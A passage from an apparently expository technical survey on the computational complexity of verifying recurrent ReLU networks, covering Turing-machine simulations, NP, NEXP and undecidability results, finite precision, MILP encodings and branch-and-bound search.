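The hard networks in *Fractal Gadgets* are not recurrent. Their clause-checking blocks share a layout, but the weights in each block depend on whether the clause contains the variable, its negation or neither. The detector does repeat the same weights, and so does the network in one of the width-1 results. Bournez and colleagues show that verifying a width-1 network that runs repeatedly on its own output takes polynomial time when T is given in unary. The permitted starting values form an interval, and a continuous function maps an interval to an interval, so the algorithm only has to update the endpoints at each step.

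In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, also a preprint, Bournez and colleagues prove hardness for repeated weights with a width-4 network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The query is NP-complete when T is written in unary, and unrolling the network gives a second proof of the width-4 result for feed-forward networks. The preprint's comparison table lists the 3-SAT results of *Fractal Gadgets* as results about repeated networks, which doesn't match the construction, because the clause blocks in *Fractal Gadgets* differ from one another.

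A network of width 4 can also have many more than four ReLUs. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, the state is four numbers, but at every time step those numbers pass through a block of many layers, and the block's depth depends on the machine it simulates. The basic recurrent network in the first section has only one layer per step. To imitate a block with L layers, it would need about 4L units, in groups of four that each feed the next, and L steps for each pass through the block. Neither preprint establishes how hard verification is for a single recurrent layer with just four units.

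### Few inputs and few layers

A network can also be small in its number of inputs or layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies both cases. A network with d inputs, k hidden layers and at most n neurons per layer has at most on the order of n^(kd) linear regions. Therefore, listing the regions, the method described earlier for one hidden layer, takes polynomial time if both k and d are fixed.

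Fixing only the number of inputs, d, or only the number of layers, k, does not make the problem easy. Froese and colleagues prove that even with a single input, deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm does much better than listing the regions, because the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to d when k is fixed, and in proportion to k when d is fixed. These lower bounds apply to networks whose layers can have different weights.

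Unrolling a recurrent network for T steps gives at least T hidden layers. If the network receives new inputs at each step, the total number of inputs also grows with T. Limiting the size of one step therefore does not keep k or d fixed as the time bound increases.

Restricting how the network changes its state may help more than restricting its size. Extracting a base-4 digit multiplies small differences by 4, and Bournez and colleagues point out that a non-expansive network, which never increases the distance between two states, can't extract digits this way. They leave the exact complexity of such networks open. Width would still have to be limited, because scaling down all the weights and constants in the wide one-layer construction makes it non-expansive. The forbidden region shrinks by the same factor, and the query is still NP-hard.

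## How does the difficulty depend on the limit on time steps?

Changing only the limit T on time steps can change how hard verification is. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues prove that, for width-4 ReLU networks that run repeatedly on their own output, the verification query is NP-complete when T is written in unary, NEXP-complete when T is written in binary, and undecidable when there is no limit.

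Engineers have reason to ask questions both with and without a limit on time steps. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between reaching a state in one step, in a fixed number of steps, and in any number of steps. Its running example is a pendulum whose controller acts 20 times a second. An hour of operation is 72,000 steps, a number with 17 binary digits. A guarantee that the pendulum never enters a bad state has no step limit.

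### A Turing machine in four numbers

A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. At each step, the internal state and the symbol under the head determine the symbol to write, the next internal state, and whether the head moves one cell left or right. A Turing machine can perform any computation that an ordinary computer can, with at most a polynomial slowdown. A network that imitates Turing machines is therefore as hard to predict as a computer program.

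The network of Bournez and colleagues does this with four numbers between 0 and 1:

- x1 holds the tape to the left of the head, nearest cell first. The base-4 digits 1 and 3 stand for the tape symbols 0 and 1.
- x2 holds the internal state in its first few digits, followed by the tape from the head rightwards.
- x3 is workspace.
- x4 is a flag that starts at 0 and rises permanently if the network meets an invalid digit.

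Storing the internal state separately from the tape would take a fifth number.

Let v be the number formed by the tape digits in x2. Suppose the head reads the digit a, writes w and moves right. The cell just written is now to the left of the head, so x1 becomes (x1 + w)/4 and v becomes 4v − a. If the head moves left instead, the leading digit c of x1 moves to the front of v, so x1 becomes 4·x1 − c and v becomes (v + (w − a)/4 + c)/4.

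For example, take a machine whose internal state fits in one digit. It is in state 1, the left half of its tape is all 0s, and the right half is 0, 1, then all 0s. Then x1 = 1/3, v = 11/24 and x2 = (1 + 11/24)/4 = 35/96. If the rule is to write 1, move right and enter state 2, the new values are x1 = (1/3 + 3)/4 = 5/6, v = 4 · 11/24 − 1 = 5/6 and x2 = (2 + 5/6)/4 = 17/24.

Each update is linear once the internal state and the digits involved are known. The valid values of x2 for different combinations of state and symbol lie in separate intervals, so a continuous piecewise-linear function can switch from one update to another between these intervals, as in the clause-checking network of the previous section. Bournez and colleagues take this part from their earlier approximation paper, where three neurons per layer are enough. The proof in the new preprint has a gap, because it describes a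 machine step as a chain of operations that each change one coordinate using only that coordinate's own value, and no such chain could move a symbol from x2 to x1. A simple repair is for the network to copy the digit into x3 first and then add it to x1, which still takes only three neurons.

The simulation is exact, however long it runs. Each machine step takes the same number of iterations, after which the network's state encodes the machine's new configuration.

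### Flagging invalid starting points

A verifier has to consider every starting point in a box, and almost none of them are valid codes. *Fractal Gadgets* handled this with a detector and a repair stage for codes of a known length. That method doesn't work for an endless tape, because its code has no such length and no finite ReLU network outputs zero exactly on the set of valid endless codes. The new network therefore checks each digit just before the simulation uses it.

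The check relies on the function

err(s) = ReLU(1 − s) + ReLU(1/2 − |s − 5/2|)

for s between 0 and 4. It is zero on [1, 2] and [3, 4] and positive everywhere else, so err(4x) is zero exactly when x has a leading digit of 1 or 3. Each iteration starts by computing this error for x1 and for the tape digits in x2, along with a similar error for the internal state. It then replaces x4 with the largest of these errors and the old x4. A maximum of this kind can never fall, and the forbidden region requires x4 = 0, so a run that meets an invalid digit can never count as a violation.

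The starting value x1 = 1/8, for instance, is 0.02 in base 4. Its leading digit is 0, err(1/2) = 1/2, and x4 rises to 1/2 in the first iteration and never decreases. Without the flag, the simulator could enter the forbidden region from this starting value, because its behaviour on invalid codes is arbitrary.

Invalid digits that the head never reaches go undetected, but they don't affect the result. A run depends only on the digits it has read, so replacing every unread digit with a 1 gives a valid code with the same sequence of internal states. Therefore, if any starting point leads to the forbidden region, some validly encoded tape makes the machine accept.

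### One reduction, three source problems

The starting set requires x2 to begin with the digits of the machine's initial state, sets x3 and x4 to 0, and leaves the tape digits free. The forbidden region requires x2 to begin with the digits of the accepting state and x4 to be 0. Both sets are boxes, so linear inequalities can describe them. Choosing a starting point means choosing a tape, so the network can reach the forbidden region in time exactly when some tape makes the machine accept in time. Bournez and colleagues also leave x1 free, which would allow symbols on the left half of the tape, which is blank in the source problems. Fixing x1 at a single value prevents this.

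The same construction then gives all three results, each from a different question about Turing machines.

| Time bound | Question about the machine | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|
| T in unary | Does it accept some tape within T steps? | NP-complete |
| T in binary | Does it accept some tape within T steps? | NEXP-complete |
| None | Does it ever halt when started on a blank tape? | RE-complete, so undecidable |

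When the time limit is written in unary, the problem is hard by a reduction from ordinary satisfiability. A machine reads truth values from the tape and checks the formula's clauses in polynomially many steps.

When the limit on time steps is written in binary, the difficulty comes from formulas that are too long to write out. A small logic circuit describes such a formula by taking a clause's number and returning that clause's three literals. A circuit of modest size can describe a formula with 2^50 variables. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is a standard NEXP-complete problem. The machine reads an assignment from its tape, runs the circuit for each clause in turn, and accepts if every clause is true. This takes exponentially many steps, but a bound on the number of steps has only polynomially many binary digits.

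With no limit on time steps, the reduction is from the halting problem, and the starting set is a single point. This point is a valid code, so the simulation doesn't need the flag x4, and the query is already undecidable at width 3.

The network can stay fixed as the problem grows. A universal Turing machine reads the rules of another machine from its tape and imitates it, so a network built from a universal machine can run any program. Bournez and colleagues construct a fixed width-4 network this way, with the program written into the starting set. If an exact verifier for this network ran in time polynomial in T and in the length of the starting set's description, P would equal NP.

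The same three classifications hold for recurrent networks that receive a new input at every step. These networks are at least as hard to verify as networks without inputs, which are a special case. For the upper bounds, the certificate must now include the activation pattern of the whole run, but its length is still polynomial in T. If T is unbounded, a program can solve the query for T = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first yes.

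Bournez and colleagues show that keeping the width small doesn't help once the number of steps can grow. They conclude that the difficulty of verification grows with the number of steps and not with width. The claim about steps follows from their theorem, but the claim about width is too strong, because one wide layer is enough to make verification NP-hard.

### How long must the witness be in the binary case?

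The main text of *Iterated Narrow Networks* argues that the binary query is in NEXP by describing a procedure that guesses a starting point in polynomial time and then simulates exponentially many steps. A starting point guessed in polynomial time has polynomial length, which cannot always be enough unless NEXP equals EXPTIME, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time without guessing. If it were always enough, a program could try every such starting point in exponential time, since there are exponentially many and each simulation takes exponential time.

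The appendix gives a correct version, in which the guessed starting point has a length polynomial in T itself, which is exponential in the length of the question. This length fits the source problem, where an assignment to 2^50 variables fills 2^50 cells of tape.

A remark in the appendix explains the choice of class by comparing two problems. Deciding whether the machine accepts within T steps is EXPTIME-complete if the tape is given and NEXP-complete if the tape can be chosen freely. The free choice changes the class only because the tape can be exponentially long. If the tape were limited to polynomial length, the problem would stay in EXPTIME, by the argument above.

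Some unsafe networks have no short bad starting point. For example, suppose a machine accepts only if the first N tape symbols are 0 and the next is 1. It needs little more than a counter, so its rules are short even when N is huge. In base 4, an accepted tape starts with N digits of 1 followed by a 3, which puts v above 1/3 by at most (2/3) · 4^(−N). Any fraction p/q other than 1/3 differs from 1/3 by at least 1/(3q), so q must be at least 4^N / 2, which has about 2N binary digits. For N = 1,000,000, every bad starting point takes about two million binary digits to write down, while N itself takes 20.

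Because the binary query is NEXP-complete, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer every instance of it. This rules out a general shortcut that skips most of the time steps and runs in time polynomial in the number of digits in T. Writing T in binary does not make a particular query, such as one with T = 1,000,000, any harder to answer.

### Undecidability without a time limit

The undecidable case has the longest history. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines if their activation function equals the ReLU up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. Heikki Hyötyniemi later did the same for networks with ReLUs, using a simpler kind of machine with two counters instead of a tape.

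*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) adapts the counter machine to a feed-forward ReLU network that controls a physical system. The network takes the system's state as input and outputs an action, and the system then moves to a new state. The paper proves that the query is undecidable even when the system's next state is just the network's output.

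A two-counter machine runs a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is already 0, jumps to another line if a counter is 0, or stops. The network's three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their values after one instruction. For whole numbers, ReLU(1 − |line − k|) is 1 if the machine is on line k and 0 otherwise, and a few ReLUs can compute it. The network uses a test like this to switch on the part that carries out the current instruction, while the parts for all other instructions pass the three inputs through unchanged. The output layer adds the outputs of all the parts and subtracts the surplus copies of the inputs.

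The network starts at the single point (0, 0, 0) and enters the forbidden region when the line number equals that of the stop instruction. All weights are whole numbers, and six hidden layers are enough. Schilling and Zimmermann then reduce these to one wide hidden layer, with seven iterations of the new network simulating one of the original. The new network is equivalent to the basic recurrent layer of the first section, because its linear output layer can be merged into the weights of the next step. Undecidability therefore doesn't require many layers per step. However, two-counter machines are exponentially slower than Turing machines, so this proof doesn't yield the NP and NEXP results for bounded queries.

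Hosseini and colleagues prove two related theorems about verifying several networks that act in a shared environment. They write properties in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the pole always stays upright" or "the pendulum eventually reaches the top". Verification is decidable if the property concerns a fixed number of steps and undecidable in general otherwise.

When the number of time steps T is unbounded, a search over ever larger T eventually finds a violation in every unsafe network. But no correct procedure can eventually confirm every safe network, because running it alongside the search would decide the query, which is undecidable. Any sound method must therefore run forever or answer "unknown" on some safe networks.

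Many particular networks still have simple proofs. Consider this counter program:

- Line 0: add 1 to the first counter.
- Line 1: if the second counter is 0, go to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

The first counter grows without limit, so the state never repeats, and checking step by step would never finish. But the statement "the line is 0 or 1, and the second counter is 0" is true at the start, and every step keeps it true. It also excludes line 2, so the program never stops. A set of states with these properties is called an inductive invariant. The hand proof for the toy network in the first section used the set containing only z = 0.

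Hosseini and colleagues search for inductive invariants automatically. They proved, for each of four angle limits, that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. Each proof took under 12 seconds and applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics. For a controller with one layer of 32 units, two of the four queries reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

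### Does finite precision remove the problem?

Both undecidability proofs need a state that can hold unlimited information. The counters of Schilling and Zimmermann grow without limit, while the four numbers of Bournez and colleagues stay between 0 and 1 but may need ever more digits. A real computer has finite memory. For example, four double-precision numbers have at most 2^256 joint values, about 10^77. The shortest run to a bad state never repeats a state, so any reachable bad state can be reached in fewer than 2^256 steps. The unbounded query is therefore decidable on any real machine.

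Decidable problems can still be very hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists expect it to be strictly larger. The finite-precision query is in PSPACE because a procedure can guess a run one step at a time, storing only the current state and a step counter. A standard theorem then shows how to eliminate the guessing without using much more memory.

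The problem is also PSPACE-hard, even if the hidden state contains only 0s and 1s. A recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine restricted to n cells of tape by using a few hidden units per cell to record the cell's symbol, whether the head is there, and, if so, the machine's internal state. The next contents of a cell depend only on that cell and its two neighbours. ReLUs can compute this dependence exactly, since "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1) and "not a" is 1 − a. Deciding whether such a machine ever accepts is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Rounding never occurs in this network, so the hardness result holds for 8-bit integers as well as double precision.

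| Time bound | Exact arithmetic | Fixed number format |
|---|---|---|
| T in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| None | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |

The results for exact arithmetic hold for networks of width 4. In a fixed-precision number format, the hard networks must get wider as the problem grows, because each unit stores only a limited number of bits. Four units in double precision have a very large but fixed number of states, so complexity classes are no longer a useful measure of the difficulty.

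### Why the construction has to magnify differences

The width-4 simulation fails in double precision after a few dozen steps. Every time the network removes a digit from x1 or x2, it multiplies the remainder and any error in it by 4. After 26 removals in a row, a rounding error of 2^(−53) grows to 1/2, which is more than the gap of 1/3 between valid numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3.

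The magnification is also why Bournez and colleagues needed an exact simulation. A network that only approximated each machine step would need an accuracy of about 4^(−k) to stay correct for k steps, so its weights would need more digits as T increased. One fixed network could then not simulate exponentially many steps, let alone an unlimited number.

The same obstacle limits what they can prove about curved activation functions. Isac and colleagues showed that, for exact queries with sigmoid or tanh, it is an open question whether any algorithm exists, even for a single pass. Bournez and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a tolerance δ. The correct answer is yes if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and no if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. With T in unary, this version is NP-complete at width 6 for most common curved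 functions, because two extra neurons can approximate a ReLU closely enough. With T in binary, the complexity is open, because the permitted error per step becomes so small that writing it down could take a number of digits proportional to T.

All three ReLU results also hold for five-dimensional neural ordinary differential equations that advance in discrete steps. In these equations, a network specifies how fast a state changes. It is unknown whether the results hold when the state changes continuously.

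Non-expansive networks never magnify differences, and some practical designs limit the weights to guarantee this. Bournez and colleagues write that they "believe" bounded queries about such networks fall outside the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, but offer no proof.

For non-expansive networks, the query with T written in binary is in PSPACE if it allows a tolerance. Two runs that start within δ of each other stay within δ at every step, so it is enough to check a grid of starting points instead of the whole box, and each grid point has a short description. Rounding errors add up from step to step instead of multiplying, so polynomially many digits are enough even when T is exponentially large. This argument does not cover the exact query, because a run may touch the forbidden region at a single point, and then no tolerance is small enough.

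Without a time limit, the difficulty depends on whether each step shrinks the distances between states or merely does not increase them. If every step at least halves the distance between any two states, all runs converge to the same point. When that point lies strictly outside the forbidden region, checking a finite number of steps settles the query for all time. A rotation preserves distances, so runs that start away from its centre do not converge. For example, rotating the plane by the angle whose cosine is 3/5 takes only rational weights, but the angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn. A point away from the centre therefore never returns to exactly the same place, and a verifier cannot simply wait for the run to repeat.

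## How many binary variables does an exact encoding need?

If the activation pattern is fixed, verifying a bounded run is a linear program. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) treats the pattern as unknown. Its constraints are also linear, but some of its variables must be integers, here 0 or 1. Each binary variable records the phase of one ReLU at one step, so a single MILP covers every activation pattern. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi accept MILPs. A recurrent network with n ReLUs per step needs at most nT binary variables for T steps. Some published encodings are much larger because they recompute old hidden states or carry inputs through layers that don't use them.

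### One ReLU in four inequalities

Let s be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that s lies between known bounds l and u, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode y = ReLU(s) with one binary variable δ and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ s
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ s. Together with y ≥ s this gives y = s, and y ≥ 0 then rules out negative s, so the unit is active. The inequality y ≤ uδ becomes y ≤ u, which is true anyway.

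If δ = 0, the inequality y ≤ uδ becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. Then y ≥ s means s is zero or negative, so the unit is inactive. The last inequality becomes y ≤ s − l, which already holds because s is at least l.

Hosseini and colleagues give a shorter version that replaces the two upper limits with the equation y = δs. It has the same solutions, but it multiplies two variables, so it isn't linear, as a MILP requires. The two upper limits avoid this product by using the constants l and u. Encodings of this kind are called "big-M", where M is a constant large enough that the binary variable can switch a constraint off. Several earlier verifiers used a single constant, the larger of −l and u, in both upper limits.

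The bounds l ≤ s ≤ u must hold in every run. If s could exceed u in some run, the constraint y ≤ uδ would exclude that run, and the solver might certify an unsafe network. A stable unit needs no binary variable, only the equation y = 0 if u ≤ 0 or y = s if l ≥ 0.

### What loose bounds cost

Bounds that are wider than necessary still give a correct encoding, but they make it harder to solve. A solver starts from the LP relaxation, the linear program in which δ may take any value between 0 and 1. For a given s, the relaxation allows the largest y when the two upper limits are equal, which happens at δ = (s − l)/(u − l). Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, derive the resulting limit:

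y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, this limit encloses a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU follows only the two lower sides. The error is largest at s = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to −ul/(u − l). This maximum is 1/2 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 5 for bounds of −10 and 10.

The toy network from the first section shows how such errors add up within one step. When x1 = x2 = 0, the relaxation allows y1 = 1/2 instead of 0, so the input to the recurrent unit z can be 1/2. Interval arithmetic, which keeps a separate range for each quantity, bounds that input between −2 and 1, and the relaxation then allows z_1 = 5/6. Maximising the input over the relaxation of y1 lowers its upper bound to 1/2, which lowers the limit on z_1 to 1/2. Maximising it exactly, with the binary variable of y1 restored, lowers the upper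 bound to 0, so z is inactive at the first step and z_1 needs no binary variable.

In a recurrent network, loose bounds at one step also loosen the bounds at later steps. Interval arithmetic bounds the input of z between −2 and t at step t, so the range widens with each step even though z is always 0. In other networks, this widening can make a stable unit unstable and so add binary variables.

Better bounds take longer to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for the units whose phase it leaves undecided. They measured the effect of bounds on a classifier of handwritten digits, checking whether small changes to an image could change its label. When they computed bounds over all possible images instead of over the permitted changes, the average number of subproblems the solver explored rose from about 2 to about 650. Their method also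 handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because many units were stable under small changes. A recurrent controller whose inputs vary over a wide range may have far fewer stable units.

Bunel and colleagues compared encodings on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The solver was much slower with interval bounds than with bounds from linear programs, and slower with a single M than with separate values of l and u.

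Large constants also cause numerical errors. Solvers treat a δ very close to 0 as 0. If u is 100,000, a δ of 0.00001 lets a supposedly inactive ReLU output 1. On a benchmark about colliding vehicles, Bunel and colleagues found that some MILP variants returned invalid counterexamples, which they attributed to the large constants. The errors disappeared when they had the solver minimise the network's output instead of stopping at any point that met the constraints.

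### Unrolling into layers

To encode a recurrent network, Akintunde and colleagues first unroll it into a feed-forward network in which each layer receives values only from the layer before it. The input x_T isn't needed until step T, so the earlier layers have to carry it forward. Akintunde and colleagues propose two ways to do this for a network with h hidden units and d inputs per step.

With "input on start", the first layer multiplies all T inputs by W_x, which takes T blocks of h units. One block becomes the hidden state h_1, and the others hold the transformed inputs for later steps. Each later layer uses up one of these blocks, so layer t has T − t + 1 blocks. The total is

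h(T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = hT(T + 1)/2 units.

In the "input on demand" construction, the layers carry the raw inputs forward and multiply each by W_x only at its own time step. Layer t has h units for the hidden state and d units for each of the T − t inputs not yet used, which gives hT + dT(T − 1)/2 units in total. In both constructions, the identity blocks in the printed matrices are one size too small for the dimensions to match, so these totals use the corrected sizes.

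*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes the plain unrolling used earlier to show that the problem is in NP. Each copy of the network receives its own input directly, so no unit has to store an input for later.

| Unrolling | Units in general | Units for h = 3, d = 2, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input on start | hT(T + 1)/2 | 30 |
| Input on demand | hT + dT(T − 1)/2 | 24 |
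| Direct copies | hT | 12 |

The extra units need no binary variables, because they only copy a number. In the input-on-start unrolling, replacing a copy with a ReLU would give wrong results, since it would turn a transformed input of −1 into 0. A correct encoding can represent each copy with the equation y = s, or omit it and use the original variable. All three unrollings therefore need at most hT binary variables for the hidden units. The quadratic growth comes from arranging the network in strict layers, which a MILP doesn't require, because any constraint can include any variable.

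Akintunde and colleagues write that the inputs pass through the layers "unchanged", but their general description of the MILP gives a binary variable to every node from the second layer onwards, with no exception for nodes that only copy a value.

Their procedure for a controller in a changing environment repeats more work. The controller chooses an action at every step based on all observations so far. At each step n, the procedure adds a new unrolling of length n, so a run of T steps contains unrollings of lengths 1, 2, ..., T, each of which computes h_1 again. The total number of units grows with the cube of T under either way of carrying the inputs.

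The sizes that Akintunde and colleagues report for a pendulum controller with 16 hidden units confirm this. With input on demand, the MILP has 273 variables for one step and 4,970 for eight. All eight reported totals equal four variables for every unit in every unrolling, plus 207 for each step and 2 for the whole problem. This formula assumes three inputs per step, although the paper describes only an angle and a velocity. It also counts the copying units like the ReLUs, which suggests that the tool encoded both alike. The reported totals don't separate binary variables from continuous ones, so they don't show how many binary variables were unnecessary.

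By this formula, the eight-step problem contains 828 units, while the controller has 16 · 8 = 128 distinct hidden values over the whole run. Input on start produces an even larger problem, with 11,130 variables in total.

### Building each step on the last

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, define the reachable set at step t directly from the reachable set at step t − 1, as in the recursion for R_t in the first section, without an intermediate feed-forward network. They translate this definition into constraints recursively, building the constraints for step t − 1 and then adding one new set of variables and constraints for step t.

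For the toy network, step t adds two inputs, x1 and x2, and three kinds of constraint:

- four inequalities for y1, with s = x2 − x1, l = −1 and u = 1;
- the equation y2 = x1 + x2, since y2 is always active;
- four inequalities for z_t, with s = y1 − y2 + z_(t−1).

The variable z_(t−1) and the constraints that tie it to earlier inputs already exist. The new constraints refer to that variable, so the MILP encodes each state only once. The same method works for several recurrent layers, each using its own previous state, and for a controller in an environment, where the controller's action at one step determines what it observes at the next.

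Hosseini and Lomuscio claim that their recursive encoding uses fewer variables than unrolling, but they don't give a count. It does use fewer than the procedure of Akintunde and colleagues. For the hidden units of the pendulum controller, it needs 128 sets of ReLU constraints over eight steps, instead of 828. It saves no ReLUs over the direct copies of Jacoby and colleagues, because both encodings contain each ReLU once per step.

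Using the same weights at every time step can't reduce the T binary variables per unstable unit to one. A ReLU may be active at step 3 and inactive at step 4, so the solver has to choose its phase separately at each step.

### The count for T steps

Over T steps, a network with n ReLUs per step needs at most nT binary variables and 4nT inequalities to encode its ReLUs. The size of the encoding grows linearly with T, but the number of possible 0-1 assignments is 2^(nT), so doubling T squares the number of assignments.

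Hosseini and colleagues give a linear bound for the whole system. If describing one step of the controller and its environment takes m discrete variables, describing the states at step t takes at most (t + 1)m, where the extra 1 accounts for step 0. One of their controllers lands a simulated spacecraft and has two recurrent layers of 32 units, so its ReLUs alone need up to 640 binary variables for ten steps, which gives more than 10^192 assignments. The choice among four possible actions adds more binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues encode a maximum with one binary variable per candidate and require exactly one of them to equal 1.

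For the toy network at T = 3, the 512 activation patterns correspond to nine binary variables. Since y2 is always active, six variables and 64 assignments are enough.

The forbidden region can fix more phases. A violation at T = 3 needs z_3 > 2. No step can raise z by more than 1, because y1 is at most 1 and y2 is at least 0, so z_2 must exceed 1 and z_1 must exceed 0. This makes z active at all three steps. Each step must also raise z, so y1 must be active every time. Of the 64 assignments, only the one with every unit active is left, and the linear program in the first section showed that it contains no violation. At T = 10 there is more slack, so the same argument fixes only the last three phases of z and leaves 17 of the 20 binary variables.

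A cleverer encoding can't avoid linear growth in general. Consider a network that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with

2x − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

This rule doubles x up to x = 1/2, after which its output falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1. Each step uses one unstable ReLU and one always-active ReLU that carries x. Only the unstable one needs a binary variable, so the standard encoding of T steps has T binary variables. After T steps, the value is a zigzag function of the starting value with 2^T straight pieces.

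Suppose another MILP describes the same relation between start and end with k binary variables. For each assignment of those variables, the remaining constraints are linear, so the pairs of start and end values they allow form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A convex set that lies on a zigzag can't extend around a corner, so each assignment covers at most one straight piece. The encoding therefore needs at least 2^T assignments, and k is at least T. A particular safety question may still need fewer binary variables, or none. For example, it is easy to show that this network's value never exceeds 1.

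### A variable count is not a hardness proof

As printed, Theorem 1 of Hosseini and colleagues establishes that verification is decidable for properties that concern a fixed number of steps. Its proof breaks the property into statements about single steps and turns each into a MILP with at most (t + 1)m discrete variables. The only proof in the appendix shows that verifying properties without a time limit is undecidable. Hosseini and colleagues write that Theorem 1 proves the "high computational complexity" of the recursive encoding, but neither proof gives a lower bound on the work that bounded verification takes.

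The printed proof also has a gap in the step from simple properties to combined ones. It treats "A or B" as decidable because A and B are each decidable, but the separate answers aren't enough to decide "A or B". If some runs satisfy only A and the rest only B, both answers are no even though every run satisfies "A or B". The theorem is still true, because one MILP can search for a run that violates both A and B.

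If the m discrete variables are all binary, then by this count solving 2^((t+1)m) linear programs is always enough, but fewer may suffice. For example, in the width-1 networks of Bournez and colleagues, a single ReLU repeated T times can have T binary variables and 2^T assignments, yet verifying it takes only polynomial time.

Bounded verification of these systems is nevertheless NP-hard whatever the encoding, because they include ordinary recurrent ReLU networks, to which the 3-SAT construction applies.

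## Why can the solver's search grow exponentially?

With nT binary variables there are 2^(nT) possible assignments, but MILP solvers seldom try them one at a time. They use branch and bound, which can discard large groups of assignments at once. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig invented the method in 1960, and Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, call it the underlying algorithm of all modern MILP solvers. The search stays small if the solver can discard most groups early. In a recurrent network, the hidden state carries errors in the solver's bounds from one step to the next, and these errors can make the solver search longer before it can discard any group.

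### Solve an easier problem, then split

To decide whether a bad run exists, branch and bound repeats four steps:

1. Solve the LP relaxation, with the final state restricted to the forbidden region.
2. If the relaxation has no solution, discard this subproblem, because it contains no bad run.
3. If the solution satisfies y = ReLU(s) at every ReLU, it is a real bad run, and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, pick a ReLU whose phase is still open, create one subproblem for each phase, and start again on both.

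*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the same loop, using an auxiliary variable for the gap between a ReLU's output and its input. With this variable, a split only changes the bounds of existing variables and adds no equations.

The subproblems form a tree. Its leaves are the subproblems that the solver settles without another split, and a tree with N leaves has 2N − 1 subproblems. Each split fixes one more phase, and the relaxation is exact once all nT phases are fixed. No path therefore has more than nT splits, and the tree has at most 2^(nT) leaves.

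The solver can stop at the first bad run if the network is unsafe, but it has to close every leaf if the network is safe. The verifier Marabou can output the whole tree as a proof of safety, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof's size could be exponential in the number of neurons. The size of the tree is also a reasonable proxy for running time, because the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of the total time spent computing bounds, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

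### What a split removes

For an unstable ReLU with input bounds l and u, the LP relaxation allows the whole triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), as the previous section showed. This triangle is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph, because any such set must contain the straight line between the graph's endpoints. Fixing the phase replaces the triangle with one of its two lower sides, so the unit no longer contributes any error.

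Some solvers use a looser relaxation. Reluplex, as Bunel and colleagues describe it, limits the output from above only by y ≤ u. With bounds of −1 and 1 on s, the output at s = 0 can then be as large as 1, compared with 1/2 under the triangle relaxation.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that the triangle is optimal only if nothing is known about s except its bounds. In a network, s is a weighted sum of other variables, and the bounds on those variables can justify further inequalities that tighten the relaxation.

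### Many linear pieces, no search

The number of linear pieces in a network's behaviour does not determine the size of the search. The zigzag network of the previous section repeatedly replaces a number h in [0, 1] with

2·ReLU(h) − 4·ReLU(h − 1/2),

which gives 2^T straight pieces after T steps. The query is whether the value can exceed 1.

The first ReLU is always active. The second has an input between −1/2 and 1/2, so the triangle for its output r is r ≥ 0, r ≥ h − 1/2 and r ≤ h/2. The first two inequalities imply that the new value, 2h − 4r, is at most 2h and at most 2 − 2h. One of these bounds is always 1 or less. The third inequality implies that the new value is at least 2h − 2h = 0. The new value therefore stays in [0, 1], and the same argument applies to the next step. A solver that computes bounds this way proves the property for any T without splitting, by solving two small linear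 programs per step.

The bounds have to come from the relaxation. Interval arithmetic treats 2h and 4r as independent, so after one step it allows any value from −2 to 2.

### One linear piece, exponential search

The toy network in the first section always outputs z = 0, a function with a single linear piece, yet branch and bound can need exponentially many leaves to prove that z_T is at most 2. The counts below come from a hand calculation, not from a solver run or a published result.

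At each step, z increases by at most y1 − y2, where y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y2 = x1 + x2. The triangle for y1 gives y1 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, so

y1 − y2 ≤ 1/2 − (3/2)x1 − (1/2)x2 ≤ 1/2.

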